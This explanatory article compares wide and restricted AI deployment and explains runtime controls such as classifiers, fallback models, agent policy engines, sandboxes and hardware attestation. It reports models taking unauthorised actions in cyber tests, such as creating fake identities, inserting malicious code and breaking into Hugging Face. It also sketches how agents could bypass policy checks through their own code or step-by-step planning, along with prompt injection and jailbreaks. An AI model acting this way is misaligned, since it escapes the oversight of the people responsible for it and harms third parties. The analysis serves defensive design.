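# Wide AI Deployment with Verifiable Runtime Controls Compared with Restricted Deployment

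## Wide release with controls, and restricted release

After a company trains a large AI model, it has to decide who may use it. The company can keep the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, on its own servers or distribute them. This choice is mainly commercial for most software, but for the most capable models of 2026 it is also a matter of safety, because many of their skills are dual use, meaning that they serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. For example, a model that can find a security flaw in a web browser for its maintainers can find the same flaw for a criminal.

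Developers can choose between two broad policies. *Wide deployment* means releasing a model to the general public or to any paying customer, through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. *Restricted deployment* means limiting a capable model to its developer, chosen partners or approved customers, for a time or indefinitely.

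The case for wide deployment of a risky model depends on *runtime controls*, which are mechanisms outside the model's judgment that check, block, limit or record what it does while in use. One example is a separate program that reads each request and blocks the dangerous ones. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is not a runtime control, because the model itself decides whether to refuse. A control is *verifiable* if someone other than the party making claims about it can check those claims.

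A developer can apply both policies to one model. When OpenAI prepared to release its model Astra in September 2026, it reserved the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Asking who may use a capability is therefore often more precise than asking who may use a model.

### The stages of access

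Access widens in five stages. The narrowest is internal deployment, in which only the developer's own staff use the model, either before release or instead of it. They often run it as an agent that uses tools over many steps, for example to run code. Access can grow gradually even within this stage. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra had to pass tests of whether it behaves as intended and then spent a period under tighter limits before the company made it more broadly available to staff as a coding agent.

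A developer can also limit access to chosen partners. In April 2026 Anthropic decided against general release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its large jump in capabilities. It instead offered the model to participants in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. The programme had roughly 50 partners at first, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June. A government can have a say in who gets access. The US government approved the first 20 or so companies to get OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

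At the verified-user stage, people apply for access and the developer checks who they are. OpenAI set up such a scheme for security work (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). This kind of scheme can reach far more people than a partner list. By April, OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios (*OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026).

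The next stage is release to the general public, which Anthropic reached in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) described the model as the first widespread release from a significantly more powerful class. Users still only send requests to a model that runs on servers operated by the developer or its cloud partners, so the developer can later tighten the controls or end everyone's access.

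With downloadable weights it can do neither. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy, retrain it to remove its safeguards and pass it on. The hardware requirement is some barrier. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) put the processors needed to run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at $200,000 or more, but noted that small models derived from those of the Chinese company DeepSeek could run on a personal computer. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by 18 experts from companies, universities and civil society, warned that the harms of such a release can be irrevocable. Downloadable weights therefore fall outside wide deployment as defined above, although they give the widest access.

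### Breadth of access and strength of control

How many people can use a model is separate from how tightly it is constrained, so these stages don't form a single scale from safe to risky. All four combinations of wide or narrow access with tight or loose constraints occur.

| | Strong controls | Weak or weaker controls |
|---|---|---|
| **Wide access** | Claude Fable 5 | Llama 3.1 405B, run from downloaded weights |
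| **Narrow access** | Astra inside OpenAI, August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 |

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 make the cleanest comparison because they share the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company released Fable 5 to the public with the strongest safeguards it had ever applied, and Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners with fewer safeguards. Anthropic has kept this arrangement, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are also one model, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

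In August 2026, Astra had even fewer users, yet OpenAI was tightening its controls. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists isolated test environments, restricted network access and monitoring of all the model's work as an agent. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

Keeping the weights private makes control possible, but the developer still has to exercise it. Bateman and colleagues point out that a developer who keeps a model closed but does not monitor its use or enforce its terms gives up much of the safety benefit.

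Mythos 5 also illustrates a common tradeoff, in which a developer blocks fewer requests the better it knows its users. The developer relies on trust in the user instead of control over the model, which is reasonable as long as the danger comes from the user.

### Misuse, and models that act on their own

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) distinguishes two ways in which a model with strong hacking skills can do serious harm. One is misuse, in which malicious people get the model to attack something for them. The other is unauthorised action, in which the model does something that neither its users nor its developer intended. Researchers call a model that behaves this way misaligned. Even if nobody involved is malicious, an agent told to pass a hard test might break into the computer that holds the answers.

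Some evidence of this comes from outside the companies. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). They included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most came from Mythos 5, which the public could not use. The count shows that the behaviour occurs, but without the number of test runs it gives little indication of how common it is.

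Restricting access reduces misuse because fewer people can attempt it. It does not change how the model behaves when an honest engineer gives it a long task and the passwords to carry it out. Restriction could even make unauthorised action more likely if the developer relaxes its controls for people it trusts or gives the model access to sensitive in-house systems. OpenAI says the danger of unauthorised action applies to internal development as well as to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company's earlier monitoring did not cover every run in which a model used tools.

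Runtime controls can also protect against one danger but not another. A filter that blocks requests for help with attacks will not stop a model that later takes unauthorised actions on its own while carrying out an innocent request. For this reason, OpenAI gave Astra an additional monitor, which reads the model's reasoning and actions and stops work that appears unauthorised. Such a monitor may miss a criminal who splits an attack into steps that each look like ordinary work. Anyone who claims that a policy makes a model safe should therefore specify whether it protects against misuse, unauthorised actions by the model, or both.

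### From GPT-2 to safety frameworks

OpenAI ran an early and much-debated experiment with restricted release when it presented GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The model was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and OpenAI withheld the full version over concerns about malicious use. It published a much smaller version at once and larger ones over the following nine months, while it and outside partners studied the risks.

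Researchers at the Middlebury Institute raised a worry about release by showing that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies. Other results favoured release. In a Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of the largest version's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest, so the increase in size seemed to add little credibility. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it published the full weights.

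It is hard to draw a lesson from the fact that little harm was seen, because it fits equally well with the delay having prevented harm or there having been little to prevent. Other groups had built larger models before the last stage of the release, which limited what OpenAI could achieve by waiting.

GPT-2's staged release ended with the weights public. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argues instead for letting people use a model without giving them a copy of it. It claims that releasing only part of the information about a dual-use technology works badly, because people learn either too little to use it at all or enough to use it for any purpose, including harmful ones. Microsoft researchers had tried partial release with a chatbot called DialoGPT, which they published without the code that produces text. Users could not use the model unless they found substitute code online, which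 gave them full use of it.

Under structured access, the developer lets people use a model without giving them the information behind it. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what, either through the software itself or through procedures such as vetting. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to escape the use controls. Both are easier to apply when the model runs in the cloud, where the developer can also withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. Shevlane's early example was GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, which OpenAI offered to approved users through an API. To the objection that structured access concentrates power in AI companies, Shevlane replies that regulators or other bodies could make the access decisions instead. On this view, wide deployment with controls and release to selected partners are both forms of structured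 access that differ in who gets access and what those users may do.

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes six levels of release: fully closed, staged, hosted (through a website or app), API, downloadable, and fully open, where the training data and other components are also public. More openness makes outside audits and research easier, but it also makes risks harder to control. Solaiman adds that developers can gate hosted, API or downloadable access by selecting who gets it. Gating can fail, especially when a model is downloadable. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

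In September 2023, companies began publishing safety frameworks that begin to address when a developer should widen access. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve of them. Nine use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. All twelve include safeguards on deployment, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. Eleven cover protecting the weights from theft, which remains a danger under restricted deployment because a thief can run the model without any controls. The frameworks give more attention to misuse than to misalignment or loss of control, which METR lists by name for only three companies, Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI.

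Under OpenAI's framework, the company must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches the "High" threshold. At the "Critical" threshold, it also needs them during development, whatever its release plans. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. This sort of framework sets a condition for moving from restricted to wide deployment without favouring either policy, and the company judges whether it has met the condition.

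Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, observed that a model's risk depends on who receives access and what kind, and that companies decided both ad hoc. OpenAI's framework at the time included limiting dangerous models to trusted parties but did not define "trusted". Companies can also change their commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic said the world could be less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued.

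### Events of 2026

- 5 February: OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber for verified security workers.
- February: Anthropic withdraws its commitment to pause training.
- 7 April: Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing partners.
- 14 April: OpenAI announces a wider Trusted Access scheme and a more permissive model for it, GPT-5.4-Cyber.
- 2 June: Anthropic extends Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations.
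- 9 June: Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to partners.
- 12 June: The US government puts export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspends them for all users.
- 26 June: OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to about 20 government-approved companies.
- 1 July: Fable 5 returns to users worldwide.
- 8 July: The US government lifts its restrictions on GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026); a White House official denies that OpenAI needed permission.
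- July: OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
- 7 August: OpenAI pauses internal work on Astra that does not meet stricter security requirements.
- 18 August: OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in training its latest models.
- 1 September: OpenAI rates Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first model it has placed at that level.
- 1 September: Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 to the public and keeps Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported.
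- 3 September: OpenAI releases Astra to the public as GPT-6 Astra.
- November: Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations.

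## How runtime controls work

Developers use runtime controls to screen the text that goes into and comes out of a model, and to check an agent's actions before it takes them.

### One request through a classifier system

Suppose someone gives Claude Fable 5.2 a code file and asks it to build an attack on a flaw in the code. The request first goes through *safety classifiers*, separate AI systems that read requests or outputs and block those they classify as harmful. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, these checks run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of the user. Text the user did not write can therefore trigger a block.

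If a classifier blocks the request at this point, Fable writes nothing. Otherwise Fable starts to answer and the screening continues. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic built this kind of screening for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's older design used one classifier to check the request and another to check the answer alone. It missed some harmful answers because an answer can look harmless without the question. The newer design checks the answer together with the question every few words as the model writes, so it can stop an answer partway through.

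Running a large classifier over all of a company's traffic is expensive, so the system works in two stages. The main model already computes millions of internal numbers as it writes, and a *linear probe* takes a weighted sum of some of them to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. This costs almost nothing. For one mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues put the cost of a probe at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), against about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. A probe's score can jump on a single token for no good reason, so the researchers average it over neighbouring tokens. If the average passes a set level, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

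final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The researchers tried this in a shadow deployment, in which a system scores real traffic without acting on it. During December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of Sonnet 4.5's traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. An earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers had refused 0.38%. OpenAI also screens in two stages, but its lightweight first stage checks whether the topic is biology, while the probe checks for signs of harm.

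In Anthropic's apps, most blocked requests go to a less capable model, called a *fallback*. Cybersecurity requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, and biology and chemistry requests go to Claude Opus 5. A request that tries to extract Fable's private reasoning gets no fallback. The fallback model has its own safety systems and may also block the request. If it doesn't, the user gets an answer labelled with the name of the model that wrote it and a notice that the model has changed. The conversation stays with the fallback model until the user switches back to Fable. If the original request is still in the conversation at that point, Fable's classifiers may block it again.

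Fallback is optional for businesses that use the API. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, their software receives a response marked as a refusal, usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". If the business has turned fallback on, the response also records which model declined and which one answered. When a classifier stops an answer partway, the weaker model can continue from the text that has already reached the user. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* adds that the model's own refusals arrive as ordinary text. A customer can therefore count them separately from the control's blocks, which helps show how much of a model's safety comes from the control.

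The programmer Simon Willison drew attention to a policy in Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5 under which the model would, without notice to the user, become less effective on requests about building advanced language models. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and switched to a visible fallback. Without a notice, people can't report a mistaken block, because they can't tell a control from a weak answer.

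The last step is to analyze stored traffic after the conversation. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, so a system that judges each exchange alone and then discards it will miss the pattern. Anthropic therefore began storing all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days. It also uses the data to study new attacks and find false positives (harmless requests that a control blocks), according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

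This later review has gaps. Under the storage rules in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, some eligible businesses can use Fable for a limited time without any of their traffic being stored. Anthropic is also introducing a scheme that lets a business keep the stored traffic in its own cloud account. Automated systems still scan the traffic, but the flags go to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic needs to look. This should work well against a thief using a customer's stolen password, but less well if the customer is the attacker. The classifiers that act during a conversation stay on under both arrangements.

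### The threshold and the safety margin

A classifier gives each exchange a score, and the developer sets the threshold at which the system blocks it. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, so the developer can't choose it from the classifier alone.

Cunningham and colleagues set most of their thresholds by adjusting each classifier until it refused 0.1% of the ordinary conversations in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. They then measured how many attacks it stopped. For the first stage of one two-stage system, which uses little computing, they instead chose a threshold that flagged the vast majority of known attacks. They could do this because a flag at that stage only sends the exchange for a closer look, so a mistake uses some extra computing and the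 user never notices.

The *safety margin* is the band of probably harmless requests that a classifier blocks on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through. With a wide margin, a request has to look clearly safe before the model may answer it. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much wider than in any earlier release, and said it accepted the frustration this would cause so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available.

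The margin can also limit the harm from a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A jailbreak often unlocks only one narrow behaviour. If the classifier's boundary lies well short of the dangerous requests, someone who gets slightly past it reaches material that is probably harmless. The margin does not protect against a jailbreak that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

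### Four categories of cybersecurity request

To train its cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Example | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files for money | Block every request |
| High-risk dual use | Turning a software flaw into a working attack for an authorised security test | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
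| Low-risk dual use | Finding a flaw that other available models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Fixing a flaw that someone has already identified | Allow, apart from some false positives |

Anthropic bases the categories on how much attackers and defenders each gain from a model's help. Defenders regularly do some of the prohibited things, such as trying to evade their own detection software, but Anthropic judges that attackers gain far more from help with them. Professional security testers do high-risk work every day. Whether it is legitimate depends on who does it and with whose permission, and the text of a request rarely proves either. Unless the developer also checks who its users are, a classifier that uses only the text has to block honest testers along with criminals.

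Finding flaws is the hardest activity to classify. Anthropic wants Fable to help find flaws that other widely available models could find, because defenders need to fix them, but wants to block it from finding flaws that usually only top experts can find. The distinction depends on *uplift*, the help a model gives an attacker beyond what other available tools already give. The correct category for a request can therefore change when a rival company releases a better model, even if Fable stays the same. The classifier must also judge how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it. Some error seems unavoidable, which may be one reason Anthropic blocks so much of the low-risk category.

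### The biology update of August 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. According to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), tests had shown that the model could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon. Useful and harmful work are also hard to tell apart in biology. Researchers who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the general release by weeks or months.

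Anthropic introduced the more precise classifier on 7 August. It had rewritten the classifier's *constitution*, the written rules about what to block and allow, to describe harmless uses in much more detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training examples from the rules, and retrained the classifier on them. In the company's testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable could now help most people who wanted to understand a lab result or a symptom. It still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so professional biologists gained little.

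Anthropic could also have cut fallbacks by raising the threshold, but then more harmful requests would have got through. Retraining can avoid this by improving how well the scores separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The 85% figure measures only fallbacks, so it doesn't show whether more harmful requests now get through. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, which is reassuring but much less exact.

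### Why most flags are wrong

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when harmful use is rare. If 100 of 1,000,000 sessions are harmful, a classifier that catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones.

- Harmful sessions flagged: 99% of 100 = 99
- Harmless sessions flagged: 1% of 999,900 = 9,999
- Share of flags that are right: 99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

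Catching the one harmful session the classifier missed would barely change the share of flags that are right, but reducing false alarms would change it a great deal. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.05% of harmless sessions, it would raise about 500 false alarms, and roughly one flag in six would be right. That 0.05% is close to the refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured, although they counted single queries rather than sessions, and only for weapons-related topics.

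Anthropic launched Fable 5 with much more cautious safeguards, which it reported triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. At 5%, a million sessions would produce 50,000 fallbacks, and if 100 of the million were harmful, at least 99.8% of the fallbacks would affect people who meant no harm. Not all of these would be classifier errors, because Anthropic chose to block whole topics, but the users would still lose Fable's answer.

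A single flag is therefore weak evidence against a person. In the original example, a company that closed every flagged account would shut out about 100 innocent users for each guilty one. Fallback is a more proportionate response because a harmless user who triggers it still gets an answer from a fairly capable model.

A second check can increase the share of flags that are correct. If another classifier with the same error rates checked the 10,098 flagged sessions, and the two made their mistakes independently, it would flag about 98 of the harmful sessions and 100 of the harmless ones, so about half of its flags would be correct. Real classifiers tend to make mistakes on the same ambiguous requests, which makes the gain smaller. This overlap is one reason to pair a probe with a separate classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attempted jailbreaks, the scores of these two agreed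 less closely than those of two separate classifiers.

Rare misses also add up, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But that person would probably also leave dozens of blocked requests, and a long run of blocks from one account is much stronger evidence of an attack than a single block. A company that stores traffic can see such a run.

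### One agent action through a policy check

An agent can do harm without writing anything that a text classifier would flag. Suppose a company's agent reads the customer database to prepare a sales report, then proposes to email the report to an outside address. Reading the database and sending email are both part of its job, but the combination could leak private data.

In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) propose putting a *policy engine* between the agent and its tools. The agent's model can only propose the email. The engine intercepts the proposal, checks it against the company's rules, and then allows, pauses or blocks the action. The paper sets out a framework but reports no experiments. Kaptein and Khan work at Kyvvu, a company that is developing such an engine.

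The simplest check is whether the agent has permission to act. If nobody has given the agent the right to send email outside the company, the engine blocks the email whatever it contains. This check is harder when agents get their rights from other agents, as they often do. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes that rights should only shrink as they pass down a chain. For example, a manager who can read sales and salary records might give a planning agent access to only the sales records, and a writing agent that works for the planner could then never reach the salary records. Each right also expires after a set time.

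Narrow permissions can limit the damage when an attacker manipulates an agent. A web page or support ticket can contain hidden instructions that an agent may follow, an attack known as *prompt injection*. Tallam's design assumes that the attack may change the agent's plan, and relies on the agent lacking the rights to carry out the new plan. It does not try to detect the injection. The agent can still do damage within the rights it has.

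If the agent is generally allowed to send external email, the next check could be an *approval gate*. The engine saves the agent's state, shows a person the proposed email and the steps that led to it, and waits. Tallam also lists several options between approval and refusal. The engine could reduce the agent's rights, change the action (for example, by removing customers' names from the report), or delay it until a condition is met.

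Approval gates depend on reviewers' attention. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a large group of agents can produce more requests than anyone can meaningfully review, and that a reviewer facing pages of context under time pressure may approve everything. They propose asking for approval selectively, after automatic rules have handled the clear cases.

This works only if the agent can't reach the email system by another route. An agent that can run its own code might write a small program that sends email directly, bypassing the policy engine. The company therefore needs a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses the code can reach. Kaptein and colleagues concede that without such limits their engine's guarantee is only an assumption about how the company has built its systems. Even in a sandbox, the engine may treat a long script as a single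 step and miss a violation inside it, unless the sandbox also reports what the script does as it runs.

When something goes wrong, the engine can end the task, and the company can revoke the agent's rights so that it can't start again. Tallam also includes rollback, which reverses an action that has already taken effect. Rollback can restore a changed database record but can hardly undo an email that someone has read, so checking an action beforehand is more useful than checking it afterwards. The company must also decide what happens if the engine breaks down. Tallam and Kaptein et al. favour a *fail-closed* design, in which no action goes ahead without a working check. This is safer, but it means that every agent in the company stops if the engine fails.

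The checks need not slow an agent down much. The core of Tallam's engine took less than ten microseconds per decision in the author's own tests. Tallam has not yet tested the full design on working agents, so its effect on how many tasks they finish is unknown.

### Why an instruction is weaker than a check

A company could instead write "never send customer data outside the company without approval" in the agent's instructions. This helps and takes little effort. But the instruction is just more text for the model to take into account, and the model may misread it, give it too little weight, or follow a conflicting instruction hidden in a document. As Kaptein and colleagues describe it, an instruction makes bad *paths*, the sequences of steps an agent might take, less likely, whereas a check removes any path in which the forbidden action would take place.

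The difference matters most at scale. If an instruction reduced the chance of a forbidden email from 1 in 100 tasks to 1 in 10,000, the agents would still send about 100 forbidden emails over a million tasks. A check that blocks every outgoing email without a recorded approval would stop all 100, regardless of why the model proposed them.

A control can be enforced without being accurate. A safety classifier's decisions are enforced because the model can't overrule them, but they are estimates, and some are wrong. A check for a recorded approval is both enforced and exact. Kaptein and colleagues want rules to be deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same result and an auditor can later reproduce any decision from the log. A deterministic rule can still be a bad rule, but people can find out exactly what it did.

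### Rules that depend on earlier steps

Ordinary access control checks whether an agent may perform a type of action. It doesn't take into account what the agent did earlier, so it can't enforce a rule such as "no external email after reading confidential data". A company could ban all external email, but that would make the agent much less useful. Alternatively, it could record the agent's steps and use that record when checking each new action.

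Kaptein and colleagues write each rule as a function of the agent's identity, the steps it has taken, the action it proposes, and a record shared by all the company's agents. The function returns a number from 0 to 1 representing the probability that the action would break the rule. In one of their examples, the company labels its data by sensitivity. When an agent tries to send anything outside the company, the rule divides the highest sensitivity level the agent has accessed by the maximum level. An agent that has read data at level 8 out of 10 scores 0.8, and one that has read only public material scores 0.

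The engine then combines the scores *p* from all *n* rules into the probability that the action breaks at least one of them:

*v* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

If a second rule gives the same email 0.5, then *v* = 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The company decides which values of *v* lead to a pause and which to a block. The formula treats the rules as independent. Kaptein and colleagues point out that, as a side effect, many low scores can add up to a block. For example, twenty rules that each return 0.05 give a combined score of 0.64.

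The bigger weakness is that nobody yet knows whether the scores are true probabilities. Of the actions that score 0.8, 80% should be violations, but checking this would take a large collection of past agent runs labelled by hand. For now, Kyvvu's engine treats the scores as severity ratings. Yes-or-no rules avoid the problem, and Kaptein and colleagues expect most useful rules to be of this kind.

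For most rules, the engine can store a few facts and update them as the agent works, so it doesn't need to reread thousands of steps each time. These facts include the highest sensitivity so far, whether a person has given approval, and the number of steps.

Enforcing some rules also requires the shared record. In a bank that must keep its advisers apart from its traders, an advisory agent may read about a pending deal and then ask a trading agent for help. Each agent stays within its own permissions, so only a check that covers both can detect that information has crossed the barrier. The full log contains much of the sensitive data the rules are meant to protect, so the company has to guard it too.

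A record of earlier steps won't necessarily stop an agent that plans around it. Kaptein and colleagues assume that agents won't study the rules to find a series of harmless-looking steps that adds up to a forbidden result, but they call this assumption fragile. The assumption already looks doubtful for the most capable models. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents is at least evidence that a determined agent will try routes its developers didn't anticipate.

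### Which rules a runtime check can enforce

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) offers six criteria for deciding whether a rule suits a runtime check. They are rules of thumb that Koch has not tested on real deployments, but they separate easy cases from hard ones well. The table applies them to a rule from Koch's purchasing agent example and to one that many businesses would want for an agent that deals with the public.

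| Criterion | "Purchases above €5,000 need human approval" | "Do not mislead the customer" |
|---|---|---|
| Must the check come before the action? | Yes, because the order commits the company | Usually, because the customer may act on the message |
| Can software see the relevant facts in time? | Yes, the order states the price | Only partly, since it sees the message but not what the customer knows or believes |
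| Is the rule precise? | Yes | No, because a true statement can mislead by what it leaves out |
| How much human judgment does it take? | Almost none | A great deal |
| Is a mistake hard to undo? | Often | It varies; a correction may come in time |
| Does the log show whether the agent complied? | Yes | Often not, even when the log is complete |

The purchasing rule passes easily, but it needs careful wording. An agent could place two orders of €3,000 each, and a check on each order separately would allow both. Checking the running total for each supplier would prevent this.

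The rule about misleading customers fails on the most important points. An agent might tell a customer that a phone is "water resistant" without mentioning that the guarantee excludes water damage. Whether this misleads the customer depends on what they asked, what they already knew and what a reasonable person would infer. Koch gives a low rating to a similar requirement, that a purchasing agent's ranking of suppliers should be "fair, explainable, and contestable", and assigns it to careful design, regular audits and human review of exceptions.

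A business can still enforce parts of the rule. Automatic checks can compare every price in a message with the price list, require a standard warning whenever the agent mentions a guarantee, and hold any promise of a refund until a person approves it. A classifier can flag messages that look deceptive for a reviewer, though it will raise some false alarms. Staff can read a sample of conversations and follow up on complaints. An agent could pass every automatic check and still mislead someone, so the business shouldn't claim that it enforces the original rule. Koch warns that a narrow test can quietly replace a broad requirement in this way.

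Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers also rely on a proxy. Anthropic wants to keep Fable from helping attackers, but a classifier can't observe a person's intentions, so Anthropic blocks requests based on their subject and technique and adds a margin for doubtful cases. This rule blocks an honest security tester who needs a working exploit but still lets an attacker get help with ordinary debugging.

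## What it takes to verify a runtime control

A company can describe its classifiers and policy engines in detail, but customers and governments can't watch them work. To check the description, an outsider has to separate four claims, because strong evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The control exists | Source code, or a demonstration to an auditor | The company may not have switched it on |
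| It is running now | Attestation from the hardware | Some requests may take another route |
| Every request passes through it | A review of the network, and a comparison with records that someone else keeps | The control may let harmful requests through |
| It prevents the harm | Tests with known harmful requests, attacks by skilled testers, records of incidents | Attackers may find a method that nobody tested |

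A customer can easily get some of this evidence by sending a request that the classifier should block and checking whether the response is labelled as blocked. A block shows only that the control worked for one account at one moment. The need for complete coverage is easy to overlook, and OpenAI's earlier monitoring of its own models had incomplete coverage.

### How attestation works

*Attestation* is cryptographic evidence from hardware that a particular program is running unaltered. It relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a part of a processor that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine, including the machine's owner. A hospital could use attestation to check that its AI supplier runs the same classifier that an auditor examined.

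1. When the supplier's machine loads the classifier, the processor computes a *hash* of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the program.
2. The processor holds a private key that ordinary software can't read. Its manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
3. The hospital sends a new random number. The processor signs the number and the hash together, so the supplier can't reuse an old statement.
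4. The hospital uses the manufacturer's certificate to check the signature, then compares the hash with the auditor's.

The last step depends on what the hash covers. If it covers the classifier's code but not its threshold, the supplier could set the threshold so high that the classifier blocks nothing, and the attestation would still pass. The hospital also needs someone to have read the program that was hashed. If the supplier keeps its code secret, the hospital has to trust the auditor who read it.

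Attestation doesn't by itself show that the hospital's requests reach the attested machine. The supplier could run one such machine for inspections and send real traffic elsewhere. One solution is to encrypt each request so that only the attested program can read it. The hospital must still trust the hardware, because someone who extracted the processor's private key could sign false attestations, and the supplier has physical access to its own machines.

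*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) proposes an agent control built on such hardware. Its main example is an agent that recommends cancer drug doses for children. The hospital writes its rules as a grammar that defines every permitted order. Before the model chooses each token, a program in the trusted environment rules out any that would break the grammar. The model can run on ordinary hardware because its output must pass through this program.

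Each remote attestation takes 200 milliseconds or more, so attesting for every token of a 500-token answer would add at least 100 seconds. Sharma's design attests once per *epoch*, which lasts 60 seconds in the hospital example, so a 200-millisecond attestation takes up about 0.3% of the time. Between attestations, the program only compares the hash of its current rules with the hash that passed attestation, which should be very fast.

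The drawback is that agents can briefly follow outdated rules. Sharma imagines 5,000 agents that each make 100 recommendations an hour. If they all lost contact with the source of new rules, they could make about 8,300 recommendations in the minute before the system halted, far fewer than the 168 million they would make during a 14-day manual review of a rule change.

### Signed records of what an agent did

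An auditor investigating an incident needs to know what the agent did and which rules applied at the time. An ordinary log is weak evidence because the company that runs the agent can edit it. In *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026) propose replacing log entries with signed receipts. In their example, an advertising agent tries to launch a campaign. Its permissions allow this, but its owner's rules require a review. The strictest judgment applies, so a person has to approve the launch.

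1. The checking service writes a receipt that contains the proposed action, each judgment, the final decision, and the version and hash of the owner's rules.
2. The agent signs the receipt with its own private key.
3. The service signs the receipt and the agent's signature together. If anyone later changes either, the service's signature no longer matches.
4. The service adds the receipt to a ledger that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.
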